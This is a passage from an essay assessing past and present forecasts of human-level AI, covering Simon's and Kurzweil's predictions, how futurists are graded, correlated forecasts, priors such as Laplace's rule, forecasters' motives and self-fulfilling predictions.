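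Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages, including the reasoning behind the ten-year forecast. Earlier programs had solved only well-defined problems, for which a reliable procedure was known. Simon and Newell had written a program that looked for proofs of theorems using heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to. Other programs could tell the letter O from the letter A, play checkers reasonably well or compose music. Simon admitted that examples were "still very few", but he based his forecast on these programs and on how quickly the research was moving.

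The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten. At the time of the speech, computers could handle only what Simon called the rudiments of chess. He had no measurements of how fast they were improving or how much stronger a champion was. The machine that eventually won relied far more on fast hardware and enormous searches than on humanlike rules of thumb. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the authors' own chess program and remembered laughing at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". The writer misdates the speech, so the memory isn't perfect, but the doubt was justified.

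In 1994, Simon told *Omni* magazine that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. This assessment was generous because it ignored the ten-year deadline. No program proved a notable theorem largely by itself until 1996, when one proved the Robbins conjecture, and mathematicians could dispute the importance of that result.

### Simon on "any work a man can do"

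In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The capability he described is close to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though he didn't require the machines to be cheaper than human workers.

Simon had explained his reasons in a 1960 essay, which Langlois (2002) quotes at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Programmers had learned to write programs that handled complex information, so computers could take over a growing range of thinking and deciding. Engineers were meanwhile automating factory and clerical work. Given both developments, he expected machines to be technically able to fill every human role in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years".

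The essay contains a reason to doubt that date. Simon thought computers would match the brain's problem-solving within about ten years, but that people were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Organisations also employ cleaners and drivers, so his forecast depended on automating the physical work he considered hardest to replace.

Simon was also wrong about the part he considered easy. Langlois argues that people solve everyday problems with a huge amount of unspoken knowledge about what to ignore. Someone making a midnight snack doesn't consider most of what is logically possible in a kitchen, but a program that manipulates symbols has no such knowledge unless somebody supplies it. The theorem-proving program that had encouraged Simon didn't need it.

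In the same essay, Simon expected people to move out of assembly work and routine maintenance and into design, management and personal services. He reasoned that firms would use machines where their advantage was greatest, even if machines were better at everything. Langlois thinks this prediction has held up remarkably well. Its success is a weak test of Simon's economics, though, because machines have not become better at everything.

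### Good on an ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes his definition of this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. He argued that such a machine could design even better ones.

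Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and proposed a theory of how groups of neurons work together. This was a good guess about the method, since today's leading systems are large neural networks. But he couldn't derive a date from a theory of neurons. To make large networks work well, researchers needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in the twentieth century. Armstrong and Sotala list another of his forecasts, from 1962, among those based only on the forecaster's feelings.

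"More probable than not" is also a weak claim. If Good meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, not much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Someone certain of the same outcome would have scored 1, but lists of failed predictions usually treat the two predictions alike.

### Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' grades

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made predictions for 2009, 2019 and later. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, so by his count 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

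Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. They rated about half right and half wrong, in results he published in 2013. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements from the predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers judged more than half of the statements plainly false.

Part of the gap for 2009 arises because Kurzweil counted predictions as "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two of the deadline. Most of it probably comes from different readings of the predictions. For example, he wrote that telephones that translate speech would be "commonly used" by 2009. This may count as a hit if the technology only had to exist, but it is a miss if many people had to be using it. Forecasters remember what they meant and naturally prefer the more favorable reading.

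The volunteers' grades are more trustworthy because the volunteers had less at stake, but they knew whose predictions they were grading, and some may have had strong opinions about him. Armstrong and Sotala recommend hiding the predictor's name when assessing a non-expert's prediction, and doing so would help here too.

Getting half of a long list of specific ten-year predictions right would be much less impressive if many of them described things that were already spreading in 1999 than if most were surprising at the time. Neither grading shows which is true, because neither compares Kurzweil's predictions with those a well-informed but cautious person would have made then.

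The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions treats Kurzweil too harshly. It quotes him as predicting that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019, but Armstrong and Sotala quote him as saying that his 2029 date for that test is one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions. Kurzweil's 1999 book describes reports of computers passing the test by 2019, but adds that these tests wouldn't satisfy knowledgeable observers.

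### Whether futurists do well at all

Karnofsky, who had defended Cotra's model as a way to set bounds, wanted to know whether long-range predictions are so bad that people should ignore them. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right nearly half the time, and Heinlein did clearly worse. Karnofsky summed up his view in the title of a 2022 post, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

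The programmer Dan Luu disagreed later that year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He read the work of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku, and judged that most of those he could score were right 10% of the time or less. He also thought Arb's scoring was far too generous.

Luu and the volunteers assessed some of the same author's work and reached very different accuracy figures, so the result depends on the grader. Luu was strict about vague predictions and gave little credit for predicting things that were already happening. His standard is better for deciding whether to rely on a futurist's specific claims. Karnofsky asked only whether people who speculate decades ahead sometimes know anything, and even a modest number of correct predictions on difficult questions would suggest that they do.

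The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's collection. He had won all his bets, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. This strategy is close to the "no change" rule, which is usually right but by design never predicts a large change.

### Hinton, Musk and Amodei

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, with one hit and four misses. Three of the misses are in the table.

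| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "Within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Better on some narrow tasks, not the whole job |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed on any broad definition |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI will be "writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for programmers in general |

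Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also said that people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger judged his forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and it cites an increase in American radiologists from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase makes his advice look bad, but his forecast was about performance, not employment. In January 2020, a Google study in *Nature* reported that an AI system beat six radiologists at reading screening mammograms, which are one kind of scan and a small part of the job.

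In the same talk, Hinton also said it might take ten years, though people who quote him usually leave this out. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. That may well be true, but his prediction has to be scored as he stated it.

Musk said "probably", so his miss should count less against him than if he had claimed certainty. If he meant 70%, his Brier score is 0.49. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by 2027 at the latest. One postponement proves little, but a forecaster who keeps predicting that the event is a year away should lose credibility with each miss.

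Amodei's forecast didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he claimed that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Outsiders couldn't easily check this, and few people who heard the original forecast would have thought it applied only to a handful of AI companies and their customers. The 90% figure also measures AI's share of the lines of code, not of the work, since a programmer may spend more time deciding what to write and checking it than typing.

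The one prediction that the Ledger counts as correct is also odd. The Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, based on his bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, which was closer than Christiano's 8%, but he hadn't said that it would happen.

The Ledger's 20% success rate is based on only five settled cases, chosen because they were high-profile, so it provides almost no evidence about AI forecasts in general. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, were used to check its verdict on Hinton and gave the same verdict. Both were probably trained on the many articles that call him wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had worked independently.

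### Predictions that machines would not succeed

People have also been badly wrong about what machines couldn't do. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. Even Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in 2014 that this would take another ten years, but it took less than two.

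Hut's reasoning was sensible, because Go has so many more possible positions than chess that Deep Blue's search method would have been hopeless. But he assumed that programmers would have to use much the same method, and AlphaGo instead used neural networks to judge positions and choose which moves to examine.

Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Simon, by contrast, had thought that chess was a step towards general intelligence. Both were wrong about what chess showed, because the machine that eventually beat the best human players could do nothing but play chess.

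Some sceptics were right. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he won. People remember the bet less than Hut's remark, perhaps because its outcome was not surprising.

Levy's bet had a deadline, so either side could win it. But a prediction that machines will *never* do something can be proved wrong but not right, so a list of settled "never" predictions will contain only failures, however good the sceptics' judgment is.

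### Whether past failures count against current forecasts

The simplest argument from the record is that people predicted human-level AI too early before, so they are probably doing so again. In its favour, public forecasts made before 2000 and those made after it put human-level AI a similar number of years away. Forecasters who were learning from events might have been expected to shorten or lengthen that gap. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* calls this weak evidence that new information has little effect on such forecasts. It is weak because, as with the Metaculus dates, a forecaster can reasonably keep giving the same number of years as time passes.

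The early forecasters also expected human-level AI sooner than others in their field did. Michie's respondents in 1972 put it about 50 years away, much further than the six public predictions from before 1980. People who speak out publicly still tend to give earlier dates. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and the overall difference was around a decade. This alone is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of a company head's public date.

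Most successes also follow a run of failures. Suppose someone had announced every year from 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. The first 30 announcements would have been wrong and the next ten right. The record would have looked worst in 1987, when the prediction first became correct.

The failures are still informative, because each year without HLMI is some evidence that it is hard. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that hasn't happened in *N* years has a chance of *n*/(*N* + *n* + 1) of happening within the next *n* years. If we count the 69 years from Simon's speech to 2026, the chance of HLMI within 20 years is 20/90, or 22%. The starting year is arbitrary, and the rule ignores everything known about AI except that HLMI hasn't arrived. A much higher estimate, or one near zero, needs other evidence to support it.

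Forecasters today reply that, while Simon had a few programs and an impression of speed, they have measurements of computing, benchmark scores and time horizons. Chess shows how much such measurements can help. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, because programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year and the best people were hardly improving. Simon had predicted the same event, but Kurzweil could extend a measured trend to a known level, and he was right to within a year. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also conclude, from five case studies in *Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, that models do better than expert judgment.

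Forecasters of HLMI can extend trends, but they don't know what level those trends must reach for HLMI to arrive. The AI Futures Project therefore had to guess the time horizon an automated coder would need.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only hard work and money from progress that needs new ideas. This distinction helps in judging how much better the new methods are. People can predict the first kind of progress fairly well, as with the release date of a video game, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Simon's date was wrong because the field needed ideas that nobody had yet. If today's AI methods need only more computing and engineering to reach HLMI, the old failures are weak evidence about current forecasts. If AI needs another breakthrough, a forecaster with excellent data on computing could be as far off as Simon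 was.

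## Combining sources that depend on one another

Averaging the predicted dates is a good way to combine forecasts when each forecaster has separate evidence. But AI forecasters watch the same model releases, study the same test results and read one another's predictions, so ten forecasts may contain little more information than two.

### How one piece of evidence gets into many forecasts

METR's time horizons are especially widely used. The AI Futures Project built models on them, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict them, and the rule of thumb for interpreting Epoch's index relies on them. When Field and colleagues asked researchers in 2025 what evidence would change their minds about automated AI research, several cited METR's measure, which was then about five months old. One scientist at an AI company said that if the trend is right, "you can put it on a calendar".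 If METR has misjudged the lengths of its longest tasks, all these forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

Some people also contribute to several forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how the dates of 15 forecasters have changed since 2023. Five of the 15 (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch itself) worked on *AI 2027* or its timelines model. The chart is useful for seeing how each forecaster's view changed, but the 15 views aren't all independent.

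Forecasters also use one another's dates. In an *information cascade*, people give weight to opinions they have already heard. For example, if three forecasters publish one after another, and each averages the date her own evidence suggests with the dates already published, the later dates partly repeat the earlier ones.

| | Date her own evidence suggests | Date she publishes |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2030 | 2030 |
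| Second forecaster | 2040 | 2035 |
| Third forecaster | 2050 | 2038 |

The published dates average 2034, six years earlier than the dates the evidence suggests. They also span only eight years instead of 20, so the forecasters seem to agree closely. The first forecaster's evidence counts six times as much as the third's in the average, only because she published first.

Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* considers whether people have borrowed their AI forecasts from others. In a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, for example, the median answer was that AGI would arrive in two years, and some respondents may have taken their dates from company heads. Convergence Analysis has no direct evidence of this and concedes that borrowed opinions are extremely hard to tell from independent ones.

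*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that forecasters state whose opinions they rely on, which could make dependent forecasts easier to combine. The 91 people who answered the post's reader survey in October 2022 most often relied on their own judgement or on Ajeya Cotra's, and each answer was at least twice as common as any other. A forecaster who commented on *Broad timelines* tries to avoid cascades by publishing probabilities close to their own independent view. Taking other people's opinions into account would widen this forecaster's range and make the median later.

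### When agreement strengthens the evidence

Surveys, crowd platforms and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND review that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal".

Using several methods does protect against some mistakes. A bug in a computing model can't affect a survey, and a badly worded survey question can't affect Metaculus. If only one method's forecast had changed, a fault like that might have been the reason. But ChatGPT and the models that followed it influenced the people behind all three methods. If those people read too much into that progress, their forecasts will all be too early. The agreement therefore shows that many people interpret the same evidence in the same way, but the forecasts don't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

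Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. But they also cite an "independent European policy assessment", which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. That assessment reviewed the same evidence as their paper, and RAND published both.

RAND says that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of the review. People directed the work, checked the facts and verified the citations. They saw no sign that the models' errors tilted the analysis in one direction, though they knew that different models might share blind spots. Models trained on much the same public writing are likely to repeat its most common opinions. This is another reason to treat the review as a summary of existing forecasts and not as a new one, though it doesn't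 make the review wrong. Using these companies' models to draft the review also fits poorly with its recommendation that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

A reader can look for dependence by asking which forecasts would change if one piece of evidence turned out to be false. If METR withdrew its results, the AI Futures Project would have to revise its models, but a forecast based on hardware prices would stay the same. Forecasts that would all have to change with the same piece of evidence should count as roughly one source.

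Agreement is more informative when people have reasons to disagree. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 described a similar path to automated AI research, from coding assistants to systems that do research alone. Only 11 of the 25 had ever worked at a leading AI company, so at least six of the 17 had not. But ten of the 25 joined the study through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and they may share more opinions than researchers in general.

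### How much several similar sources are worth

Statisticians have a simple formula for the value of sources that share errors. If *n* sources are equally good, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth this many independent sources:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. The table gives the results for other correlations. Its last column assumes that each source is typically wrong by ten years.

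| Correlation | Value of 5 sources | Value of 100 sources | Typical error of the average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 4.5 years |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9.2 years |

At a correlation of 0.8, another 95 forecasts of the same kind add almost nothing, but one independent forecast helps a great deal. Suppose five correlated forecasts all give 2032 and an equally good independent forecast gives 2050. A simple average of the six is 2035. But the five together carry only as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts, so the sixth should get about 46% of the weight, which moves the combined date to 2040.

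Nobody knows the correlation between AGI forecasts, because measuring it would take many outcomes. Forecasts of nearer events suggest that it is high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both greatly underestimated the chances of all four AI results that later occurred. A reader who has to guess could try correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 and see whether the difference matters.

### Choosing a starting estimate

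Evidence raises or lowers a probability the reader already has, so it helps to choose a starting estimate before looking at the trends. Laplace's rule, which uses only the number of years without success, gave a 22% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years.

Tom Davidson rejected that rule for AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy because he found severe problems with it. One is that it implies AI researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in 1957, their first year of trying, and hardly anyone would have put their chances that high.

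Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, replaces the 50% with a figure that the forecaster chooses by looking at comparable cases. The forecaster also chooses when the attempts began, what counts as one attempt, and how strongly each failure lowers the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the underlying assumption, which is that every year has the same chance of success but nobody knows what that chance is. In the simplest version, if the chance of success in the first year was *p* and *N* years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next *n* years is:

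*n* / (1/*p* − 1 + *N* + *n*)

With *p* = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. A forecaster who compares HLMI with other ambitious goals of well-funded research fields might choose *p* = 1/100. After the 69 years from 1957 to 2026, the chance of HLMI within 20 years is then 20/(99 + 69 + 20) = 11%. Another forecaster, who compares HLMI with inventions that transformed the whole economy, such as the steam engine, might choose *p* = 1/300 and get 5%. Davidson's estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

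The starting estimate still matters after a reader considers other evidence. Suppose she thinks that recent progress is five times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives within 20 years as in one where it doesn't. She then multiplies her starting odds by five. If she started at 11%, or odds of 20 to 168, her new odds are 100 to 168, or 37%.

| First-year chance | Within 20 years, before other evidence | After evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 |
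|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 21% |

Counting the same evidence twice distorts an estimate even more. If the reader with the 11% estimate multiplies her odds by five for METR's trend, and by five again for a forecast by Metaculus users who reacted to that trend, she gets 75%. If she multiplies by five a third time for a survey of researchers who had also seen the trend, she gets 94%. She should multiply once for the trend, and again only for what the forecasters know beyond it.

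The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the comparison class, and nobody can show that one class is right. The answer depends just as much on what counts as an attempt. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success reaches 50% once people have made about as many more attempts as they have made so far. That happens in 2096 if each year counts as an attempt, but in 2036 if attempts are measured by research effort and the total ever done doubles in ten years.

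A reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear first attempt and that a first attempt's chance of success is no guide to the chances of later ones. The reader is right that the starting estimate of 1 in 100 isn't a measurement. But a forecaster who refuses to choose a starting estimate still uses one implicitly, and stating the number at least lets others see how much the forecast depends on it.

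A possibility given little weight at first can come to dominate the result. A reply under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* describes someone who starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Because that rule assigns a high chance to early success, decades of failure count heavily against it. By 2020 the person is 92% sure that AGI is impossible and gives AGI only a 1.6% chance of arriving by 2036. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in 100, the failures are much less surprising, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to about 30%.

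### Motives and selection

Company heads who are raising money benefit when investors expect AGI soon. Campaigners for regulation can make their case more urgent by predicting an early date, though they lose credibility if that date passes without AGI. A sceptic who has said for years that current methods will fail has a reputation to protect. These motives make a person's statement weaker evidence, because the person might have said the same thing whatever the evidence showed.

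Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years. She thinks a company head would be 90% likely to predict it publicly if it were coming and 60% likely if it weren't. His prediction is therefore 1.5 times as likely if AGI is coming, so it raises her estimate from 20% to 27%. A researcher with nothing to gain might be 60% likely to make the same prediction if AGI were coming and 10% likely if it weren't. The researcher's prediction alone would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 60%.

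If the company head would predict AGI whatever he believed, his prediction would leave the reader's estimate at 20%. It would be evidence *against* AGI only if he were more likely to make it when it was false. But if he announced that AGI was more than five years away, the announcement would be informative, because he had reasons not to make it. With the same figures, the reader's estimate would fall to 6%.

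A reader who ignored company heads because of their motives would also lose information that outsiders don't have. 80,000 Hours points out that company heads have the best view of the next generation of systems, and judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It concludes that progress will probably be slower than they expect, but maybe only by a few years.

Motives and selection are hard to separate from knowledge. Most of the company researchers in the interviews by Field and colleagues saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants offered several explanations:

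- Strong believers in AI leave universities for the companies.
- Companies have investors to please, so they have reason to exaggerate.
- Company researchers have watched earlier objections fail at first hand.
- Academics can damage their careers by discussing the subject. One said that they risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The first two explanations suggest that company researchers' dates are too early, and the last two that academics' dates are too late. The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the sample wasn't random. Participants also reported that their colleagues tended to think as they did. If so, the opinions of seven scientists from AI companies provide much less evidence than seven independent opinions would.

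Some interviewees disagreed with the people around them. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a company scientist expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion. These opinions deserve extra weight because the speakers had less to gain from them. That extra weight should be limited, though, because the interviewers sought out contrarians, and some people enjoy disagreeing with their colleagues.

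### What revisions show

A forecaster who expects to change her mind in a particular direction should do it now. If she gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance today but is sure she will say 40% next year, she already has a reason to say 40%. Her estimate can still be more likely to fall than to rise. If she sees a 25% chance of news that raises it to 60% and a 75% chance of news that lowers it to 20%, her average estimate next year is still 30%.

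The rule applies to the probability that something happens by a fixed year. A median date can move later simply because time passes, but one that keeps moving earlier is harder to justify. In 2020, the Metaculus date for general AI was still about 50 years away, and forecast dates kept moving earlier for several years afterward.

Either progress repeatedly surprised good forecasters, or they changed their forecasts too little each time. The second explanation is plausible, since forecasters also underestimated benchmark results in those years. Several groups did change their forecasts at the same time, but that doesn't prove it, because they could all have been responding to the same surprise.

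Extending the drift would not have improved the forecasts much either. According to Convergence Analysis, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024. Another year at that pace would have moved it to 2021. Instead, it stayed at 2031 until the end of 2024 and then moved later.

FutureSearch charted a similar change of direction among individual forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and others moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart mixes slightly different definitions of AGI and rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so it shows the direction of the changes better than their size.

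These reversals count against the idea that forecasters move in only one direction. They are also further evidence of dependence, since so many people changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch links each change to the AI companies that were making news, and attributes the latest to Anthropic's progress. It also admits to a feeling about which way the next revision will go, which by the rule above is a reason to revise at once.

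Sarma and colleagues call the 2025 move to later dates a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence, and say it doesn't undo the long shift towards earlier ones. They compare Kokotajlo's date at the time, about 2030, with the medians of 2050 or later that were common five years before. But Kokotajlo already expected AGI much sooner than most people did then, so the comparison exaggerates how far opinion has moved. Successive forecasts by the same person or group are a better measure, as long as the definition of AGI stays the same.

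### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. Gordon Moore called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because manufacturers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the curve. Their American trade association used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research around it. The law held for so long partly because people believed in it, so it is weaker evidence that trends continue by themselves.

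AI forecasts may work in the same way by attracting money and talent. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest the most often make the boldest predictions. The predictions justify the spending, which in turn makes the predictions look credible. They are therefore not two separate signs that AGI is near, although the spending may still bring it closer.

Money doesn't guarantee success, though. In the 1980s, companies and governments funded expert systems, programs that applied rules written by people. The most ambitious project, Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade and did not produce human-level AI. The largest technology companies now spend several hundred times that amount on AI each year, so the earlier failure is only weak evidence about what today's investment will achieve.

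Predicting an early date for AGI can also delay it, if the prediction alarms governments into slowing development. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 60% chance if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they impose strict limits, which she thinks is 25% likely. Her overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If governments do impose the limits and AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, her 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. Scoring only her 60% forecast would unfairly give her a worse score of 0.36, because that forecast assumed governments would do nothing. To get the fairer score, she has to publish both conditional forecasts before anyone knows what governments will do.
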